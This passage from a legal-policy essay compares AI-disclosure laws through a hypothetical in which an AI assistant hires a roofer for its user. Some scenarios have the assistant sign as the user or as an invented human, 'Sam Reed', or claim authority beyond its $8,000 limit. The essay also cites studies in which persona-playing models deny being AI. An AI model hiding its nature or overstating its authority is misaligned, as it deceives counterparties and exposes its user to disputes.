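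According to the Assembly committee's analysis, section 2874(a) of California's Public Utilities Code requires a live human voice to introduce a call made by an automatic dialing machine. The speaker must give the name, address and telephone number of any business or organization represented, ask whether the person called consents to hear the message, and disclose any artificial voice in it. These disclosures are close to what Ben might want to know, but the section regulates prerecorded messages, and an assistant composes its side of the conversation during the call. Requiring a human to speak first would also defeat the purpose of having the assistant call.

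### Comparing the duties

The main rules differ on almost every element except intent, which only California's bot law requires:

| Law | Who owes the duty | Who must receive the disclosure | When it applies | Intent to deceive? | What they must learn | Maximum or fixed sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | Anyone who uses a bot | Anyone in California | Online, to encourage a sale or influence a vote | Yes | That it is a bot | $2,500 per violation, through another statute |
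| New Jersey | Anyone who uses a bot | Anyone in New Jersey | Online, in connection with a sale, advertisement or election | No | That it is a bot | $2,500, then $5,000, then $10,000 |
| Utah, general rule | A supplier | An individual who clearly asks | Consumer transactions | No | That it is AI and not human | $2,500 per violation |
| Maine | Anyone in trade or commerce | A consumer | When a reasonable consumer may be misled | No | That it is not human | Remedies for unfair trade practices |
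| California AB 1609 | A business with over $500 million in revenue | A California customer | Customer service, when a reasonable person is likely to be misled | No | That it is not human | $5,000, then $10,000 |
| Companion-chatbot laws | Usually the provider | A user | Ongoing conversations, with exceptions | No | That it is AI | Varies by state |
| EU AI Act, article 50(1) | The provider | People who interact directly with the system | Any setting, unless the AI is obvious | No | That it is AI | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
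| FCC identification rule | The caller | The person called | Artificial or prerecorded voice messages | No | Who is responsible for the call, and a number | FCC penalties |

Applied to Ana's roof, they give the following results. The first four rows assume that the conversation takes place somewhere the law treats as online, and the last assumes that the assistant telephones Ben and gives a number:

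| Law | A: signs as Ana | B: Ana's AI assistant | C: AI for an unnamed client | D: "Sam Reed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | No violation, because Ana did not intend to deceive | Complies | Complies | No violation, for the same reason |
| New Jersey | Probably no violation if Ana also writes from the account | Complies | Complies | Ana probably violates it |
| Utah, Maine, Colorado, AB 1609 and most companion laws | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
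| EU AI Act, article 50(1) | The provider probably violates it | Complies | Complies | The provider probably violates it |
| FCC identification rule, if Ana is the caller | Complies | Complies | Violated, because there is no name | Violated, because the name is false |

The bot laws require that Ben be told an AI is speaking, while the telephone rule requires that he be told who is responsible for the call. The telephone rule therefore accepts version A, in which a synthetic voice says "This is Ana", but not version C, in which it says "I'm an AI calling for a client", which is the reverse of the result under the bot laws. Only version B satisfies both.

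None of these laws requires anyone to reveal the limits of an assistant's authority, so Ben would not learn of the $8,000 limit even in version B.

### A duty that usually runs toward the consumer

Utah's general rule, Maine's rule and AB 1609 regulate a business's bot but not a consumer's. The companion laws also leave Ben out because he is not the user. California's bot law and New Jersey's act are worded more broadly and apply to "a person" on either side of a sale. California's law still does not reach Ana, mainly because she did not intend to deceive anyone. New Jersey's act may not reach her in version A, because of the shared email account, but it probably does in version D.

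The two exceptions are the oldest laws. Their definitions suggest that the legislators were worried about automated accounts that spread sales pitches and political messages, and such an account could belong to anyone. Later legislators had customer service in mind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Even New Jersey has one, the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 3668* (2026), which would require notice of AI only in communications with consumers.

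There is a reasonable case for protecting consumers first, because a company can use one chatbot on a million customers and knows its products and policies much better than they do. But a business is not always more powerful than a consumer. Ben runs a small firm, while Ana's assistant comes from one of the world's largest technology companies and can contact fifty roofers in a morning.

Suppose Ana's assistant sells her old sofa to another homeowner, Dev, through an online marketplace, and signs as Ana. Maine's rule might apply to Ana, because Dev is a consumer and the duty falls on any "person". Utah's probably would not, because someone who sells one sofa does not regularly engage in consumer transactions. Dev may therefore be entitled to a warning that Ben does not get in version A of the roofing deal, even though the software and the concealment are the same.

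### Enforcement and free speech

California's bot law has applied for more than seven years without producing a well-known penalty, and the Senate Judiciary Committee mentioned no case under it when it analyzed AB 410 in 2025. The law is hard to enforce because individuals cannot sue, prosecutors have to prove intent, and people fooled by a bot don't know there is anything to report. New Jersey's act removes the need to prove intent but still leaves enforcement to the state.

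Enforcement of the telephone rules has been more visible, though not always for the use of AI. In September 2024 the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the fake Biden calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller ID.

Broader disclosure duties also face a First Amendment objection, because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, raised this objection to AB 410. According to the Assembly committee, EFF argued that requiring disclosure for all bots, instead of only malicious or deceptive ones, served no significant interest. EFF also noted that some chatbots deliver "the speech of natural persons processed through a computer program", such as answers someone wrote in advance.

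The committee conceded that a few bots might follow a person's message so closely that the rule would affect that person's speech. But it thought language models were usually different, because no programmer chooses their words. It relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that technology may weaken the connection between a program's output and anyone's right to speak. It also pointed out that courts often uphold disclosure rules, and that AB 410 would have let a bot discuss any subject as long as it disclosed that it was a bot.

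The compelled-speech objection seems fairly weak for a roofing deal. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual and uncontroversial disclosures in advertising to prevent deception. A private negotiation is not an advertisement, but "an AI wrote this" is a factual statement, and disclosing it burdens Ana very little. The election provisions in California and New Jersey are more vulnerable to the objection, because political speech gets the strongest protection and a campaigner may have good reasons not to label it.

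The committee's reply is compatible with the rules on attribution, though there is some tension between them. A person can be responsible for words she did not choose, so the law may treat the assistant's emails as Ana's own and still require a label partly because they are not really her speech. The case for a label weakens as she contributes more to the message. When the assistant is only her scribe, Ben already has her decision, and learning that software supplied the pleasantries would protect him from very little.

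## What should be disclosed, and how a third party could check it

Before he agrees to the job, Ben might want to know that an AI is writing, whom it acts for and how far its authority goes. These facts help him make different decisions, and disclosing each one has different drawbacks for Ana, so a good argument for disclosing one may not apply to the others.

### What Ben could do with each fact

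If Ben knows that an AI is writing, he can decide how carefully to check what it says. He might phone Ana before buying materials, discount a claim that the writer has inspected the roof, or refuse to deal with software at all. Ana may then get worse terms, and may have to explain why she uses an assistant, for example because she has dyslexia. Making Ana liable for the messages can give Ben most of the protection that disclosure would, because the contract is then worth the same to him whoever chose the words, but it would not warn someone in Laura Mack's position beforehand.

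Knowing Ana's name helps Ben decide whether to take the job, because he can check that she owns the house and pays her bills. Disclosing it takes away some of her privacy and occasionally costs her money, as it would have cost Disney in Florida. Desai and Riedl explain why agency law makes a human agent who withholds the principal's name liable on the contract. The agent can supply the name most easily and avoids liability by doing so, which lets the third party make a better-informed bargain. Disclosure also means that any lawsuit will usually involve one defendant instead of two.

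This incentive does not work on software, which has nothing to lose. A legislature could restore it by making the provider liable on the contract until the assistant names its user. The provider could then name Ana or remain liable for her payment, and Ben would be protected either way.

Sometimes a seller doesn't need to know the user's name. Riedl and Desai point out that online shops mainly need to know that a bank or card company will pay. This works well for buying a book but less well for hiring a roofer, where most of the price is due after the work. Riedl and Desai also identify a gap when an assistant negotiates before any payment system is involved. A dishonest user could have the assistant make risky deals and then back out of the bad ones.

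The limit on the assistant's authority helps Ben decide whether the deal will hold. It is also the most expensive fact for Ana to reveal, because a roofer who knows she will pay $8,000 has little reason to ask for less. If he would have accepted $7,200, telling him could cost her $800. Ben needs to know whether the assistant may agree to the price under discussion. He seldom needs to know Ana's maximum, because apparent authority already protects him when he reasonably believes the assistant is authorized.

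Desai and Riedl conclude that agency law encourages disclosing that an AI is involved but does not require it. They would still train assistants to disclose this, because it would address fears about secret activity and let a business assess what it is dealing with. For example, a hotel could turn assistants away if it disliked how they behaved, and a shop could check whether they led to more returns.

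The first reason mostly concerns public confidence in the industry. The second is a better argument for a legal duty, but an "AI" label may not give a business the information it needs. Riedl and Desai describe bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. A restaurant may want to block those bots but welcome an assistant that books for a regular customer. Both are software, so the restaurant needs the customer's name to tell them apart.

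### How people treat a negotiator labeled as an AI

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured how being labelled an AI can disadvantage a player. They recruited 2,234 people in the United States for an online game in which groups of three divided 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. Each group played ten rounds, one of which determined the players' bonuses. The screen identified each opponent as a human or an AI, although all the players were human, so differences in treatment came from the label. Players could not see their own labels.

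In groups that contained both labels, players presented as AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18% (0.44 standard deviations) less than the £0.879 earned by players presented as human. Players labeled AI took part in fewer of the final deals (83.5% against 88.2%), but about 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. The difference began with the opening offers. When players labeled human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered about 3.3 points to the opponent labeled human and about 2.4 to the one labeled AI. The overall gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

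Some groups read that the AI was acting on behalf of a human, which makes their situation more like version B. This barely narrowed the gap, which was £0.148 per round in those groups and £0.160 in groups told the AI was acting independently, though the study could not quite rule out a small benefit.

The 18% is a reduction in the gains from a deal, not an increase in price. Suppose the job costs Ben $6,500 and Ana will pay up to $8,000. They have $1,500 to divide, and an even split gives a price of $7,250. If the label reduced Ana's $750 share by 18%, she would pay $135 more. This is a rough illustration, because a roofer who needs work may care less about the label than someone playing for less than a pound a round.

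*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes negotiation research as mixed, with some studies finding strong similarities between bargaining with humans and bargaining with AI, and others finding important differences. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarizes older experiments in which readers trusted text less if they believed an AI had written it. They also trusted senders less for disclosing AI use, which they took as a sign of low effort and insincerity. That reaction probably matters more for an apology than for a discussion of shingle prices, since the same summary reports that users of AI writing tools find them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people close to them.

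Disclosing an AI's reasoning, as well as its existence, can backfire too. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) tested hiring negotiations in which people could see the AI's reasoning. This seemed to help the two sides find a mutually beneficial deal when the stakes were low, but it could also expose the AI's strategy and damage trust.

These experiments can support arguments both for and against requiring disclosure. People evidently care whether they are dealing with an AI, which is a reason to tell them. But the label lowered the earnings of players who were no different from the others, so a general duty to disclose could penalize people for using an assistant even when it behaves well. The law also does not usually make buyers reveal everything that might raise the price.

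### Would an assistant admit it if asked?

A compromise would be to require assistants to answer truthfully when someone asks. This would protect a roofer who cares about the answer, and not every message would need a label. It would not help Ben in version A unless something made him suspicious enough to ask, and it would work only if assistants told the truth.

AI models often do not disclose that they are AI when they are playing a role. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models told to act as a neurosurgeon disclosed it in only 22.7% of tests. Adding the instruction "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the rate to 66.6%, and twelve of the 16 models improved by more than ten percentage points. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that longer role descriptions generally made disclosure less likely. For Hume's voice models, an explicit instruction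 to disclose helped when the question was typed but made almost no difference when it was spoken.

"Sam Reed" is also a role, so adding a line to the assistant's instructions may not be enough to make it answer Ben honestly. A provider would do better to have ordinary software add the disclosure to outgoing messages, so that the disclosure doesn't depend on what the model writes.

### Reasons to stay anonymous

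Some people have good reasons to use bots that don't identify themselves. *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who tests whether a company charges people different prices. If the researcher disclosed the experiment in every request, the company could change its behavior. Journalists, security researchers and lawyers gathering evidence can face the same problem.

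Ana has a similar interest in anonymity while she compares prices, since a shop that recognizes her assistant might quote it a higher price. Her interest is weaker once she wants a contract, because she is then asking Ben to spend days on her roof and trust her to pay, while the researcher only looks at a website. The case for anonymity therefore does little to justify hiding a customer's name from someone about to make a deal with her.

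Disclosure also makes it easier for businesses to block assistants. Desai and Riedl consider this a benefit because each business can decide whether to accept them. If Ben refuses, Ana can find another roofer. A refusal by Amazon matters more, particularly because Amazon has its own shopping assistants. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, views Amazon's dispute with Perplexity as much as a fight over control of the sales channel as an effort to protect consumers. A legislature that required assistants to identify themselves could also limit dominant platforms' use of that information to exclude competitors.

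### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

The proposed *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is mainly a response to software that collects data from websites. Its lead sponsor, Laurel Lee, complained that website operators often cannot tell who is visiting or whether software is secretly collecting their content, according to Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots*. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group, supports the bill because it would help publishers block unwanted bots, according to its *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center*. But the bill's text is broad enough to include AI personal assistants.

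It defines a bot as software that accesses "a website or other internet source" and names AI agents as an example. A *stealth bot* does not disclose its identity and purpose beforehand. It might lack an accurate user-agent string (the line of text that Perplexity declined to change for Amazon) or fail to state what it will do with a page's content.

The bill contains two prohibitions:

1. A person may not "deploy, direct, or cause to be deployed" a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden a website's technical or commercial operation.
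2. A person may not intentionally make a bot look like a "human user" if the bot is for use with generative AI.

Ana directs her assistant, so the first prohibition could apply to her if the assistant visits Ben's website without identifying itself. One visit would hardly burden the site. A large shop could argue more plausibly that assistants harm its commercial operation by skipping its advertisements, and the bill does not define "burden".

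As Brown points out, the second prohibition can be violated without causing harm. It might cover a false human name in an email, though the words "human user" suggest that the drafters were thinking of visitors to websites. Ana would still not violate it on the original facts, because she never told the assistant to pass for a human. If the assistant made up the name Sam Reed on its own, perhaps nobody intended the disguise. A provider that designed its product to sign as the user would be at greater risk of violating the prohibition.

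The disclosure would not help Ben much even where the bill applied. The bot would have to make it to the website's operator when requesting access, in a format the operator can read, and a line in a server log could be enough. The bill would not require the assistant to disclose Ana's name or her $8,000 limit.

The FTC could seek up to $53,000 per violation within six years. The bill would not authorize the FTC to write regulations, so courts would have to interpret the vague terms case by case. State attorneys general could also sue and seek compensation for residents. Ben could not sue under the act himself. The act would take effect 180 days after enactment.

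Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced the bill as H.R. 9915 on 23 July 2026, and the U.S. House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Brown found no further action as of 23 September. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Texas House Bill 914

Texas already requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI. House Bill 914, filed by Representative Suleman Lalani for the 2027 session, would extend this duty to businesses and other entities that make AI systems available to interact with consumers, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *New Texas Bill Targets AI Customer Service Conversations*. The bill would take effect on 1 September 2027.

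The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) already requires a government agency to tell people they are dealing with an AI, before or during the interaction, even if that is obvious. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, but the agency may provide it through a link to another page. Only the state can enforce the chapter, and a violator has 60 days after notice to fix the problem. After that, penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been cured and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not.

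The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Chapter 551. General Provisions* (2025) defines a "consumer" as a Texas resident acting "only in an individual or household context" and excludes anyone acting commercially, so Ben is not a consumer when he sells a roof. If House Bill 914 keeps this definition, nobody would owe him a disclosure in that sale. His own chatbot would have to be disclosed as a chatbot if it wrote to Ana.

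The bill might apply if Ana's assistant sold her sofa to Dev for his household. The duty would probably fall on the provider, since it makes the assistant available. But the chapter protects a defendant when "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way, so the provider could use that defense if Ana had told the assistant to hide that it was an AI.

### From labels to signed mandates

The simplest way to disclose an AI is a sentence at the top of the message, such as "I am Ana's AI assistant." It is easy to add, and Ben needs no special software to read it. But he cannot verify it, and a deceptive program can leave it out.

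An *identifier* for the assistant is harder to fake, because it can use a digital signature. The provider signs the assistant's requests with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key. A website can use the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the request. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, signs its requests to websites this way. An ordinary user-agent string offers no such protection, since any program can copy it.

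The law professor Jonathan Zittrain has proposed what Desai and Riedl call "a sort of license plate" for AI agents. They object that bad actors would ignore the requirement, as happens with spam. This is true, but a business could still treat software without a plate more cautiously. A license plate also lets the authorities look up a car's owner after a crash without showing the driver's name to everyone on the road. A provider could protect Ana's privacy in a similar way, by keeping a record that links each identifier to a user and releasing the name if a contract goes wrong.

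Neither a label nor an identifier shows what Ana has allowed. For that, the assistant would need a *mandate*, a signed statement of its authority. For Ana's roof, it could work as follows:

1. Ana enters the terms in a wallet or banking app: roof repair at her address, a total price of up to $8,000, valid for 30 days.
2. The app shows her the terms and signs them with her private key after she confirms with a fingerprint.
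3. The assistant attaches the mandate to its acceptance. It can pass the mandate on, but any change to the figure would make the signature invalid.
4. Ben's software uses Ana's public key to check the signature, confirms that a bank or other trusted issuer vouches for the key, and checks that she has not canceled the mandate.
5. The payment service refuses any payment that would take the total above $8,000.

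In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, a specification for signed mandates, but it will help Ben only once his bank or invoicing software supports it. Ana already has approval prompts and card limits, but Ben can't see them.

European digital identity wallets could provide a standard version. Rida explains that a wallet can hold an *attestation*, a verifiable electronic statement such as "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y". A merchant would ask for the attestation, check the issuer's signature and read the spending cap, the duration and the permitted actions. Under EU law, nobody may reject such a statement merely because it is electronic, and attestations from certain issuers have the same legal effect as paper ones. EU rules gave member states until about the end of 2026 to offer a wallet. Some banks and telecoms companies will have to accept wallets for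 identification, but small roofers will not have to, so attestations of an assistant's authority are possible but not yet common.

### What "up to $8,000" would tell Ben

A mandate would be unusually good evidence of apparent authority because it comes from Ana herself. The email address in *CSX* showed only that a company had given someone an account. A signed mandate shows what the assistant may do with it, but it protects Ben only up to the limit:

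| What Ben sees | Price | Is it reasonable to believe the assistant has authority? |
|---|---|---|
| No mandate, but messages from Ana's account and an advance deposit | $9,400 | Probably, if the price is ordinary |
| A valid mandate for up to $8,000 | $7,900 | Yes, even if Ana privately told the assistant to stop at $7,000 |
| A valid mandate for up to $8,000 | $9,400 | No |
| Ana's signed approval of this price | $9,400 | Yes |

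If the assistant agrees to $9,400 and assures Ben that Ana has raised her limit, he should ask for a new mandate because, as in *Armagas*, an agent cannot increase its authority by claiming to have more. Ben also could not hold Ana to a contract at $8,000, because nobody agreed to that price. If Ben finds rotten boards halfway through a $7,900 job and wants another $600, he needs Ana's approval for that too.

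The mandate must also state that its figure is the total price. A cap that covers only payments, like the limit on Ana's card, would not show Ben what the assistant can promise.

Showing Ben the full mandate would reveal Ana's maximum. Her wallet could instead answer yes or no when he asks whether a price is within her limit, but he could work out the limit by asking repeatedly. If he knew it was between $6,000 and $10,000, he could find it to within $125 in five questions. The wallet should therefore answer only after Ben has made a firm offer at the price he is asking about.

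A mandate can also reveal other facts. If it names Ana and her assistant, it turns version A into version B. In version C, an issuer could confirm that it knows the client and that the client has approved the price, and give Ben the client's name only if there is a dispute.

### Forged and missing credentials

A forged mandate should not normally bind Ana, however carefully Ben checked it, because apparent authority depends on what she did. She said nothing to Ben, just as Crocker said nothing to the supplier when someone else added his signature to a guarantee. Ben might still have a claim in estoppel if she had carelessly exposed her key and he had bought materials.

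If an issuer gave a thief a credential in Ana's name, it makes more sense for the issuer to pay Ben than for Ana to, because the issuer could have checked who was applying. EU law already makes businesses that provide trust services, such as electronic signatures, liable for harm they cause by intentionally or carelessly breaching their duties.

The case is harder when the signature is genuine but Ana never saw it. Suppose her assistant can operate her phone and presses "approve" itself. Ben cannot detect this, and Ana gave the assistant access, so she should probably be bound to him. She would have a good complaint against a provider that let its software approve its own spending. Step 2 requires a fingerprint to guard against this.

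A missing mandate should mean very little today, because most honest customers do not have one. Once mandates are common, their absence could become a reason to check, like the missing purchase order in *CSX*. Ben would also be on notice if he asked for a mandate and got an expired one or an excuse.

A legislature should not go further and cancel every contract made without a mandate. Ana could then omit her mandate on purpose, keep the deal if prices rose and disown it if they fell. Riedl and Desai note that a card company can often reverse a payment if the customer says the software exceeded its authority. A signed mandate would help Ben contest the reversal, but he should not lose automatically because he has none.

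Providers are better placed than Ben to make mandates common. Riedl and Desai suggest that courts might one day hold developers liable for harm caused by hiding an assistant or the person it works for. They compare developers to eBay in the 2000s, which spent almost $20 million a year on trust and safety and defeated a lawsuit by Tiffany over counterfeit goods. A provider that gave every user a simple way to sign a spending limit might get similar credit from a court. Ben would still need a way to confirm a price with customers who don't use a wallet. If Ana herself approves $9,400 by phone, that should bind her just as well as a signed mandate.
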